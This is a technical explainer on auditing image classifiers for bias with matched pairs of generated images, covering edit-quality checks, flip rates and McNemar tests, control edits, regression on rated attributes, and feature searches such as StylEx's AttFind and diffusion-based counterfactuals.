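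The check agreed with two human annotators on the validity of 89.8% and 95.3% of 128 edits, while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.7%. So it is about as reliable as a person for Ding and colleagues' purpose. For a matched pair, though, a limit of 30% outside the outline is very loose. An earring of 20 by 40 pixels covers less than 0.1% of a portrait at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a beard would usually stay well under the limit too. A tester could lower the limit, but no limit on the total area will reliably catch a small object that affects the classifier's output. The check is also of little use when the attribute affects the whole image, as the view does in an X-ray.

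### Acceptance rates from blind annotators

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used human annotators instead. They used Google's Gemini to make pictures that contradict what a model learned in training, such as a peacock with three legs. Two annotators independently answered the question the model would be given, such as how many legs are visible, without knowing which answer the edit was meant to produce. An image was kept only if both gave the intended answer and found no visible seams, blurring, hidden objects or similar defects. Keeping the annotators blind matters because someone who knows the peacock should have three legs is more likely to count three.

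| Edited property | Candidates | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Color of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |

Overall, 54.5% of the 936 candidates passed. Many of the rest had the wrong number of legs, an unclear answer or a visible defect, and a tester who didn't check the images would have used them. At the pass rates for each attribute, 100 usable images would take about 275 attempts when changing the number of legs and about 111 when changing a sign. As with the pruned faces, the accepted images may not be typical, because they show only the animals and poses for which the editor could draw a convincing extra leg.

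### Traces that people miss

An image can pass every human check and still contain generator artifacts that a classifier responds to. These artifacts distort the test results most when they appear in only one image of a pair.

This is another reason to pass both images through the same generator. For celebrity faces, *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* compared the edited face with the generator's reconstruction of the unedited one, using the same latent code for both. Wang and colleagues had Gemini reproduce the pictures they didn't want to change, so that the same model generated the images of both ordinary and three-legged peacocks.

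This removes the traces that the two images share, but the edit can add others. When Muñoz and colleagues used a StyleSpace control for age, settings beyond a certain range distorted the eyes. A classifier that reacted to the distortion would seem to react to age. FID compares broad statistics of two sets of images, which distorted eyes may hardly affect, and it did not reveal the problem. Two other measures did, showing that the edited faces had become unusually similar to one another and that a face-matching program made more errors.

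Even a good FID score needs a baseline, such as the distance between two sets of real images. *Falcon* (2026), which edits marked regions of X-ray images, used a version of FID and reported 4.08 between two sets of real images, 6.72 for the edited images, and 32.74 for images with the region blanked out. A separate measure of the discontinuity at the region's edge was 0.031 for real images and 0.061 for edited ones. The edited images were therefore much closer to real ones than the blanked images were, but the edge was still about twice as abrupt as in a real image, and a classifier might detect that.

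Nobody can list every trace a generator leaves, so it makes sense to measure how the classifier reacts to changes that should not matter. Xing and colleagues mirrored, slightly shifted and recolored the original scans, and recorded how often the classifier changed its answer. If these changes had altered the answer about as often as editing the view did, the view would have been a poor explanation. But they don't reproduce a generator's own traces. A closer control for a GAN would be to move the latent code by the usual distance in a direction that changes none of the rated attributes.

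### Which faces the generator produces

The final check is for skew across the whole collection. Muñoz and colleagues generated faces with five models, three trained on CelebA and two on FFHQ, and used a face-analysis program to classify them by race, sex and age. The program makes errors, so the percentages are approximate, but the skew was large. For the CelebA models, 75–85% of the faces were classified as white and 60–80% as female. The FFHQ models also produced mostly white faces, but somewhat more men than women. Most faces from all five models appeared to be between 20 and 40 years old, and one diffusion model produced no males between 10 and 19.

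Matching doesn't correct this. Even if every pair is perfectly matched, the average effect gives most weight to the faces that the generator produces most often. Suppose longer hair changes a classifier's answer for 5% of white faces and 20% of other faces. If 80% of the pairs show white faces, the average is 8%. In a population where half the people are white, it would be 12.5%. The tester can correct for this by reporting each group separately or by weighting the groups to match the population, if every group contains enough faces. Weighting can't correct for groups that are missing from the images, such as the teenage boys that the diffusion model never generated.

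## Measuring the classifier's dependence from the pairs

Once the pairs have passed the checks, the tester runs both images of each pair through the classifier. The classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and answers "yes" if the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The tester can measure how much the scores changed, how many answers changed, or how many more answers were wrong. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same pairs.

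### Scores and answers

Let $x_i$ be the first image of pair $i$ and $x_i'$ the second, in which the attribute is present or stronger. Let $f$ be the classifier's score and $y$ its answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Over $n$ pairs, the score sensitivity is the average change in score:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big)$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs with two different answers:

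$$F = \frac{\#\{i : y(x_i') \neq y(x_i)\}}{n}$$

The flip rates in each direction use only the pairs that started with the relevant answer:

$$F_{1\to 0} = \frac{\#\{i : y(x_i)=1,\ y(x_i')=0\}}{\#\{i : y(x_i)=1\}}, \qquad F_{0\to 1} = \frac{\#\{i : y(x_i)=0,\ y(x_i')=1\}}{\#\{i : y(x_i)=0\}}$$

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues defined all of these in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (2019), the first version of their study of a smile classifier.

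The score sensitivity $S$ averages signed changes, so opposite changes cancel. If a beard lowers the score by 0.2 on half of the faces and raises it by 0.2 on the other half, $S$ is zero, although the classifier reacts strongly to beards. Averaging the absolute changes gives 0.2 instead, but that average is above zero for almost any edit, because random disturbances no longer cancel either. A tester should therefore report both figures.

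The flip rate depends on how many images start near the threshold. A drop from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip, but the larger drop from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case with text. They swapped the gender terms in short biographies and asked the language model Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log odds of "professor" ($\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$) by about 0.5. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because most biographies were too far from the threshold for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer. Someone who looked only at flips could easily have concluded that the model was unbiased.

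### The smile classifier

Denton and colleagues trained their classifier on CelebA photographs. It was right on 89.3% of test photographs, missed 6.9% of the smiles and saw a smile on 14.4% of the faces without one. For the test, they generated faces with a progressive GAN, also trained on CelebA, and moved each latent code one unit along an attribute direction. This table shows how often the answer changed:

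| Direction of the edit | From smiling to not smiling | From not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Stubble added | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Goatee added | 12.4% | 0.9% |
| Beard removed | 0.8% | 11.8% |
| Heavy makeup added | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Lipstick added | 1.7% | 16.3% |

Facial hair made the classifier less likely to predict a smile, and makeup made it more likely. Adding and removing facial hair had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the classifier wasn't just responding to the editing. Traces of the edit would have no obvious reason to flip predictions in opposite directions. The average score also changed roughly in proportion to the length of the step.

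The error rates on real photographs mostly fit these results. The classifier missed 13.0% of the smiles on faces with a goatee and 6.7% on faces without one. It wrongly labeled 17.5% of unsmiling faces with lipstick as smiling, compared with 12.1% of those without lipstick. The error rates by age fit less well. If youth lowers the score, the classifier should miss more smiles on young faces, but it missed 6.5% on faces labeled "Young" and 8.2% on the others.

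The experiment is less conclusive about which feature mattered. Moving along the makeup direction sometimes removed a beard or changed hair length, so the results for makeup and facial hair may partly reflect the same change. Editing high cheekbones also clearly changed the mouth, so Denton and colleagues didn't count that result as evidence of bias. They called the work a proof of concept and recommended using human raters in future tests.

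The revised version of the study also reports larger effects among images with scores between 0.3 and 0.7, probably because of how a classifier produces its score. The network first computes an unbounded number, the logit, which is the log odds of a yes. It then converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a score of 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the logit raises a score of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises a score of 0.95 only to 0.97. So the larger effects in this range don't show that the classifier relies more on beards or makeup when it is unsure.

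A tester with access to the logits can avoid this compression by averaging the changes in the logits instead. Wang and Lu (2026) measure the effect of removing a visual cue this way in *Inference Dynamics*. They study only the images on which the cue had a large enough effect, which suits their purpose of tracing such effects through the network. A tester who wants the average effect needs to include the other pairs too.

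### From changed answers to errors

A changed answer may be a new mistake or a corrected one, so the tester compares each answer with the observers' ratings to measure the effect on errors. The average treatment effect is the average change in an outcome when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. It is the score sensitivity when the outcome is the score, and the change in the error rate when the outcome is errors.

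An attribute can strongly influence a classifier without changing its overall error rate. Suppose short hair makes a gender classifier more likely to predict "man". Women's error rate rises from 4% to 10%, men's falls from 8% to 2%, and the average over equal numbers of women and men stays at 6%. Separate error rates for women and men reveal the problem.

If the pairs matched perfectly, the tester could simply subtract one error rate from the other. Real pairs contain unintended changes, and discarding bad images leaves some without partners. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore estimate the effect by regression on the attributes that observers rated. In its simplest form, the model is

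$$e_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j a_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if the classifier is wrong about image $i$ and 0 if it is right, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the image has attribute $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the attributes leave unexplained. The coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much attribute $j$ raises the error rate when the other attributes stay the same.

This estimate is reliable only if the effects add up roughly as the formula assumes, which they don't if short hair causes errors only on women. The model must also include every other attribute that affects errors and varies with the one of interest, a condition that the unrated earrings in Balakrishnan and colleagues' images may have broken. It must leave out anything that the attribute of interest itself changes.

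Breaking the last condition can make a real effect disappear. Suppose a tester changes dark hair to gray and nothing else in the picture. Gray hair makes people look older, so observers rate more of the gray-haired faces as old:

| | Rated old | Error rate if rated old | Error rate if rated young | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | 20% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Gray hair | 80% | 9% | 4% | 8% |

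Only the hair changed, so it caused the three-point rise. But a regression that includes rated age will give hair color a coefficient of zero, because faces with the same age rating have the same error rate whatever their hair color. The tester would wrongly conclude that gray hair makes no difference. The beards that appeared when Balakrishnan and colleagues lengthened men's hair, however, do belong in the regression. They are a fault in the pairs, because long hair doesn't make a beard grow or make people see one.

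Because an error is either 0 or 1, Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of an error. The same coefficient therefore changes the error rate by a different number of percentage points depending on the starting rate. For example, if the coefficient is 0.7 and the starting error rate is 5%, the initial odds of an error are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Adding 0.7 to the log odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$, which gives 0.106, and the new error rate is 0.106/1.106, or about 9.6%. Starting from 30%, the same coefficient gives about 46%. To report a single number, the tester can use the regression to predict the error rate with and without the attribute for every face in the sample and average the differences.

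The effect of changing an attribute is the difference between two of their published coefficients. The model has a separate variable for each level of an attribute, such as one for short hair and one for long, and switching from long to short changes both. If short hair had a coefficient of 0.35 and long hair −0.35, the switch would add 0.7 to the log odds. The fitting method penalizes large coefficients, which makes the estimated effects somewhat too small.

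### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose a tester adds a beard to each of 1,000 different faces. The smile classifier changes its answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" in 60 pairs and from "not smiling" to "smiling" in 20. The flip rate is (60 + 20)/1,000, or 8%. The net change is (60 − 20)/1,000, so the share of faces labeled "smiling" falls by four percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between the two directions could be chance. If beards didn't push the answers either way, each of the 80 flips would be as likely to go in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

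$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-20)^2}{80} = 20$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large in about one in 100,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for the net change is 2.3 to 5.7 points.

The test only compares the number of flips in each direction. With 40 flips each way, the statistic would be zero, even though the classifier would have changed 8% of its answers. A tester should therefore report both counts.

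Comparing the directional flip rates can even suggest the wrong direction for the overall effect. Suppose the classifier labeled 800 of the original faces as smiling and 200 as not smiling. Then $F_{1\to 0}$ is 60/800, or 7.5%, and $F_{0\to 1}$ is 20/200, or 10%. The higher $F_{0\to 1}$ suggests that beards make the "smiling" label more common, although they reduced the number of faces with that label by 40. Both rates are correct, but they have different denominators, and the counts show which way the total moved.

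The sample size also limits how precisely the flip rate can be measured. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* measures flips with 160 CelebA faces, 40 from each of four groups. The researchers painted strokes by hand where hair should appear or disappear, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. With 160 faces, a flip rate of 8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample this size is large enough to detect heavy reliance on hair, but too small to compare two classifiers whose rates differ by two points.

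### Comparing with a control edit

An 8% flip rate is evidence about beards only if other edits of the same size change fewer answers. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, a language model changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. They then repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models, using paraphrases as the control. The effect was significant in only 5 of 120 tests, and none of those five concerned gender.

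The equivalent for images is a control edit, which puts the picture through the same editor without changing the attribute. Wang and Lu use a sham edit in the same region as the real edit. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) checks its object removals on 500 images by telling the same editor to preserve the picture instead. Removing an object shifted the models' answer probabilities more than this control did, so traces left by the editor don't alone explain the shifts.

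The control edit should also change about as much of the picture as the real edit does. On one of Yang and colleagues' medical questions, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of the text that was paraphrased grew from 5% to 60%. An instruction to preserve the picture may therefore change too little to be a good control for removing an object. For the beard test, an editor could redraw the lower half of the face without adding a beard. With a GAN, the control can be a step of the usual length in an unrelated direction.

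Suppose the control edit flips 5% of the answers in the 1,000-pair audit, three points fewer than the beard edit. If the two sets of flips are independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 points. The tester should also compare the directions of the flips. If the control flips 25 answers each way, the beard's net effect remains four points. If the control flips 40 answers toward "not smiling" and 10 toward "smiling", it produces a net change of three points, so only one point of the beard's net effect can be attributed to the beard itself.

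A control can also be too strong. Yang and colleagues warn that a paraphrase may alter the meaning of a medical question, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A control edit that accidentally weakens the smile would cause the same problem.

Even a suitable control won't reveal every fault in the pairs. Suppose the beard edit also closes the mouth in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, and the control edit never does:

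| | Pairs | From smiling to not smiling | From not smiling to smiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression unchanged | 900 | 20 | 20 |
| Mouth closed by mistake | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 20 |

The faulty pairs account for the entire net effect. In 40 of them, the smile is gone and the classifier correctly changes its answer. In the other 900 pairs, beards don't shift the answers in either direction. The McNemar statistic is still 20 because the test rules out only chance as an explanation.

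A fault rate of 10% is realistic. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports an audit of 141 of its examples, in which 12% had a wrong edit or a wrong description of it. The tester should therefore have observers rate the smile in both images of each pair, and decide which pairs to exclude before looking at the classifier's answers. Inspecting only the pairs where the classifier's answer flipped would remove faulty pairs from that group but leave any faulty pairs among the rest.

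### Several pairs from one face

The calculations for the 1,000 pairs assumed 1,000 different faces. If the tester instead makes four pairs from each of 250 faces, the pairs from one face will tend to give similar results, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. With $m$ pairs per face and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ pairs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

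independent ones. For $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 pairs are worth 400. The confidence interval for the net change widens to about 1.3 to 6.7 points, and the McNemar statistic falls from 20 to roughly 8.

Resampling by source face accounts for the correlation, so the tester doesn't have to know it. A program draws 250 faces at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, and keeps all four pairs of every face it draws. It calculates the net change for this sample and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Drawing single pairs instead would treat the four pairs from one face as unrelated and usually make the interval too narrow.

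The difference is greatest when a few photographs produce many pairs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* makes 2,160 comparisons per question from 48 photographs. More versions of the same photographs would do little to show whether the result holds for other people.

### Testing many attributes

If a classifier ignores all 40 CelebA attributes, a tester who tries each one at the usual 5% significance level should still expect about two significant results. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 40 results would need a p-value below 0.00125.

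Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, applied this correction to 250 tests. They tested whether 25 attributes affected how often each of five detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or synthetic, recognized a synthetic face. For each of the 46,656 possible combinations of attributes, they generated four faces with a StyleGAN model and four with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model. The correction lowered the p-value threshold from 0.01 to 0.00004.

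For each attribute, they compared the detection rate with and without it among faces that should agree in all the other attributes. They averaged the differences over all combinations and then over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, and called the result bias risk. It is closely related to score sensitivity because, for scores between 0 and 1,

$$\int_0^1 P(f \geq t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[f]$$

Averaging the detection rate over all thresholds gives the average score, so bias risk is the difference between two average scores. The faces being compared came from the same list of attributes but not from the same starting face, so they can differ in many other ways. The comparison depends on these differences averaging out.

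About 100 of the 250 tests were significant. Baldness and the absence of makeup each had a significant effect in eight of the ten combinations of detector and generator. Several detectors recognized synthetic men less often than synthetic women. At the worst threshold, the largest differences in detection rate were around five percentage points.

Those five points are more informative than the number of significant tests. An attribute with two values gives 23,328 comparisons for each detector and generator. If the differences in score between matching groups had a standard deviation of 0.2, an average difference of about half a percentage point would pass the corrected threshold, so many of the 100 effects could be real but too small to matter in practice.

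Comparing faces that matched on other attributes made the tests more sensitive. When Lamsaf and colleagues compared all StyleGAN faces with heavy makeup to all the others, they found no significant effect on one detector (p = 0.72). When they compared faces with the same combination of other attributes, the p-value was below 0.001. Differences due to age, hair and other attributes had hidden the effect in the first comparison.

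The detector UIA-ViT showed significant effects for most of the 25 attributes on StyleGAN faces but for none on Stable Diffusion faces. This suggests that the biases depend partly on the generator, although Lamsaf and colleagues attribute them to the detectors rather than the generators because the detectors' patterns of bias correlated only weakly with one another. Some of the attribute combinations are also very unusual. Every facial hair option in the published list includes a beard or a mustache, so the generators had to produce women and children with beards or mustaches. If a generator left out the beard, the comparison wouldn't measure the labeled attribute.

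### When the classifier doesn't react

A tester who finds no effect must show that the edit was strong enough to produce one. If observers see longer hair in only half of the pairs, a four-point effect in those pairs will average out to two points overall.

The tester can start by reporting the share of edits that worked, with a confidence interval. Xing and colleagues do this for their edited X-rays. (They call the share a "flip rate", but it refers to the attribute in the image, not to the answer of the classifier under test.) For a share $p$ among $n$ images, their 95% interval is

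$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If observers confirm 180 of 200 edits, the share is 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. The formula for this margin fails when nearly every edit succeeds. For 50 successes out of 50, it gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as low as 93%. The Wilson interval, which Balakrishnan and colleagues use for their error rates, handles such cases better.

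A positive control checks whether the procedure can detect an effect that should be there. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender again but asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. For hair length, the tester could run the same pairs through a classifier trained to recognize long hair. If that classifier's answers hardly change, the edits are probably too weak to show whether a gender classifier relies on hair.

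The tester should also state how large an effect the data can rule out. If 1,000 independent pairs produce 20 flips in each direction, the net change is zero, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 percentage points either way. A larger net effect is unlikely for these faces and this range of the attribute, but the result provides little evidence about the effect of a stronger change to the attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues found a negligible effect of skin tone using faces that ranged from pale to dark, so a weak edit is unlikely to explain their result.

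## Searching for features nobody thought to test

Varying hair length, skin tone and age shows only how a classifier responds to those attributes. If the classifier also relies on earrings, the tester won't discover this unless somebody thinks to test for them. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed the earrings only after collecting their ratings. A longer list of attributes helps with faces, which everyone knows well, but someone testing a classifier of retinal photographs may have no idea what to include.

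Another approach uses the classifier's output to find candidate features. A generator has thousands of internal numbers, and changing any one of them alters the picture in some way. A program can change them one at a time and keep those that affect the classifier's output most. A person then compares the images before and after each change to work out which feature changed. Each candidate still needs a proper matched-pair test.

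### Training the generator with the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called StylEx. It searches the style parameters of StyleGAN2, which control single channels in the generator's layers. An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns only to make realistic images, so it may leave out a small detail that the classifier depends on, and then no style parameter will control that detail. StylEx therefore uses the already trained classifier to guide the generator's training.

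In training, an encoder $E$ turns a real image $x$ into an intermediate code. StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to the code, converts the result into style parameters, and generates a reconstruction $x'$. The encoder and generator learn by reducing the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ comes from the usual contest with a discriminator, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is StyleGAN2's own smoothness penalty. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ penalizes differences between $x$ and $x'$ in their pixels, in the features that another network extracts from them, and in their codes. StylEx's main addition is the classifier loss,

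$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

which measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction are from those for the original. If the classifier gives a retinal photograph a 90% probability of disease and its reconstruction 80%, this loss is about 0.04. If the reconstruction has lost the signs of disease and gets only 10%, the loss is about 1.76, even if the missing signs covered very few pixels.

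In principle, the generator could also reduce this loss with adversarial patterns, so the tester has to confirm that each change the search finds is visible to people.

### AttFind

StylEx's search procedure, AttFind, takes a set of images that the classifier assigns to one class and searches for style coordinates (single style parameters) that push them toward another chosen class, such as "old".

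1. In each image, AttFind raises and lowers every coordinate in turn and records how much the logit for "old" changes.
2. It averages these changes over all the images, separately for each coordinate and direction. If a coordinate raises the average logit in both directions, AttFind ignores it as inconsistent.
3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average.
4. It removes every image whose logit rose by more than a threshold $t$ when that coordinate changed.
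5. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or it has found the desired number of coordinates.

(The loop condition in the published pseudocode joins the two limits with "or" where it needs "and", so a literal implementation could run past the desired number.)

The average in step 2 is the score sensitivity for one coordinate, measured in logits. Step 4 keeps the search from finding the same feature again and again. Suppose an age classifier labels 100 faces as young, the threshold is 1, and three coordinates raise the logit for "old" by these amounts:

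| Coordinate | On 60 of the faces | On the other 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, adds glasses | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B, also adds glasses | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.62 |
| C, turns hair gray | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

AttFind selects A and removes the 60 faces on which A had a large effect. On the remaining 40, C has an average effect of 2.0 and B only 0.3, so AttFind selects C next. A simple ranking by average effect would have put B second, even though A and B both involve glasses.

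AttFind ranks features by their average effect, so it can miss one that matters for only a few people. A coordinate that raises the logit by 3 on 2% of the faces and has no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.06, so it ranks below one that raises every face's logit by 0.1. A tester worried about a particular group should run the search on that group's images alone.

### How often the search changes the answer

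To check whether AttFind had found the features that mattered, the researchers measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped each classifier's answer on 1,000 random images. They compared StylEx against AttFind run on an ordinary StyleGAN2 and against the method Wu and colleagues had used to find a control for gray hair.

| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' method |
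|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues' method selects coordinates whose values differ between the two classes. A coordinate can differ between men and women without affecting the classifier, which probably explains the low figures in that column. AttFind directly measures each coordinate's effect on the classifier.

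For faces, training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference, so someone testing a face classifier can probably run AttFind on an existing StyleGAN2. For retinal photographs, this training was essential. Without it, the generator produced only healthy-looking retinas, and no change to its coordinates could add signs of disease.

Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped only a quarter of the classifier's answers, while changing 40 flipped 94%.

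A high flip rate in this table is not evidence of bias. The leading coordinates for the leaf and retina classifiers matched known signs of disease, and a good classifier should change its prediction when those signs appear or disappear.

### Putting a name to a coordinate

AttFind returns only a coordinate's index and a direction, so a person has to work out what changing that coordinate does to the picture. *Explaining in Style* reports two experiments on how well people can do this. In one, participants watched two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images, then picked which of two further animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would have been right half the time. Participants were right 96.0% of the time for perceived gender, 98.3% for perceived age, 91.6% for leaves and 93.3% for cats and dogs. For coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method, the figures were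 78.3%, 85.0%, 91.0% and 65.0%, in the same order.

In the other experiment, different participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the leading coordinate of the age classifier. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, the participants' descriptions all had at least one word in common.

These results show that the changes are visible and consistent, but a coordinate may still change several features together. Shen and colleagues found that making a StyleGAN face older often added glasses. A coordinate that adds glasses might also age the skin a little, and people asked for the most prominent change would still write "glasses". The tester can check for this by asking raters to list every difference they see and to judge the person's age in both images.

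Correctly naming a feature does not settle whether the classifier should use it. Older people are more likely to wear glasses, so the same question arises for an age classifier that uses glasses as for a gender classifier that uses earrings.

The search also tends to overestimate the effects of the coordinates it selects, because it picks the largest of thousands of estimates, some of which are large partly by luck. The tester should measure each effect again on images the search didn't use.

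### What experts saw in medical images

In medicine, identifying what a coordinate represents can take a panel of experts. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied StylEx to eight classifiers. Three predicted cataracts, low hemoglobin (anemia) and high long-term blood sugar from photographs of the outside of the eye. Three predicted sex, smoking and high blood pressure from retinal photographs, and two predicted abnormality and race from chest X-rays.

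They replaced AttFind's average with a count of the images on which a coordinate moved the classifier's score by more than 0.15. They first dropped 2,048 of the 5,952 coordinates that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They then tested the rest on 1,000 images and adjusted the cutoff for this count, usually around 10% of the images in each class, until about ten coordinates per classifier remained. One expert in each field chose the clearest and most plausible of these for the panel, which didn't have time to discuss them all.

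The panel included engineers, social scientists, an eye specialist and a chest radiologist. The clinicians first described what changed in the images. All the members then searched the literature and wrote down explanations independently before meeting to discuss them.

Some of the coordinates corresponded to features doctors already look for. The cataract classifier responded to spokes of cloudiness in the lens, and the hemoglobin classifier to less prominent blood vessels on the surface of the eye, a known sign of anemia. But the hemoglobin classifier also responded to eyeliner, predicting low hemoglobin more often when the eyeliner was thicker and denser.

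The engineers had called this coordinate "eye makeup", and the panel narrowed it to black eyeliner on the upper lid. The classifier also predicted the patient's sex, and the same coordinate made it more likely to predict female. Low hemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using eyeliner as a sign of sex. The social scientists on the panel also asked whether the effect would be the same on darker skin or with another color of eyeliner.

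Lang and colleagues stress that their method was not designed to establish causes. That caution applies mainly to medical claims, such as why makeup and low hemoglobin occur together. The images are much better evidence about the classifier itself, because its score changed when the coordinate changed. Eyeliner may not have been the only relevant difference between the images, and a matched-pair test could check whether it was.

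Explaining another coordinate required knowing how the data had been collected. When the corneal arcus, a pale ring near the edge of the cornea, thickened, the classifier was less likely to predict high blood sugar. The clinicians expected the opposite, because the ring is more common in older people, whose blood sugar tends to be higher. But the photographs came from a screening program for diabetic eye disease that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who stayed in the program were therefore relatively healthy, and plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

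The panel was less successful with a coordinate that moved the collarbones in chest X-rays. A higher collarbone made the classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel expected the opposite, because collarbones often appear higher in AP scans taken at the bedside, and it expected Black patients to have more of these scans because they are hospitalized more often. In this collection, however, 68.9% of Black patients' scans were AP, compared with 75.9% of White patients' scans. This might explain the result, but Lang and colleagues leave the question open. The panel could have explained the opposite result just as easily if the proportions had been reversed, so an explanation of this kind needs its own test.

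The experts couldn't make sense of some of the other coordinates at all. A tester can still report that such a coordinate affects the classifier, but can't easily decide whether the feature is incidental or ask raters to check it.

### Searching with pretrained diffusion models

Each medical generator took eight days to train on four of Google's specialized chips. StyleGAN also performs poorly when pose, distance and background vary widely between images. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) avoids training a new generator by using existing diffusion-type models: Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs and PathLDM for microscope images of tissue.

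Their method changes a picture until the classifier gives a chosen answer $y'$. It starts from a noisy version of the picture's code $z_0$. While the diffusion model removes the noise step by step, the method steers the current code $z_t$ toward a lower value of

$$\beta\,\ell\big(\hat f(D(\hat z_t)),\,y'\big) + \lambda_1\lVert z_t - z_0\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert z_t - z_0\rVert_2$$

$\hat z_t$ is an estimate of the finished code, $D$ turns it into an image, and $\ell$ measures how far the answer for that image is from $y'$. The other two terms keep the code close to the original, and $\beta$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. The method also restores parts of the image that have hardly changed, which keeps the edit local.

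Zeid and Bender train $\hat f$, a copy of the classifier, to give similar answers but respond more gradually to small changes. Searching with the original classifier often produces adversarial examples. In a test with a hair-color classifier, 44.4% of the flips found using the original classifier also flipped a smoothed copy's answer, compared with 86.7% of those found using the smoothed copy. This comparison favors the second search because its images were already optimized against a smoothed copy. Having people judge the images would be a more independent check.

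To find more than one feature, the method makes a second version of the picture without changing the regions it changed in the first, so it can miss a feature that occupies the same place as another. For example, if the first version changes a smile, the second can't add lipstick, which was one of the features that affected Denton and colleagues' smile classifier.

The higher resolution can reveal small features. In portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the search found that a classifier of blond hair also responded to blue eyes, which often accompany blond hair. An older method that worked at lower resolution missed this. The finding comes from example images, so a tester would need pairs that change only eye color to measure the effect.

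Changing one StylEx coordinate has a similar effect on every image, so the tester can name the coordinate once and then measure it on thousands of faces. A diffusion search makes a separate edit for each picture, so the tester has to look through many edits and notice what they have in common.

### Sorting the edits into true and false

The edits that change the classifier's answer can be sorted by whether the correct answer changed too. Delzer and Bender call an edit a true counterfactual if both answers changed and a false counterfactual if only the classifier's did. For their classifier that relied on a watermark to detect smiles, a true counterfactual changes the mouth, while a false one makes the watermark bolder and leaves the mouth alone. The false counterfactuals are the ones to examine for incidental features.

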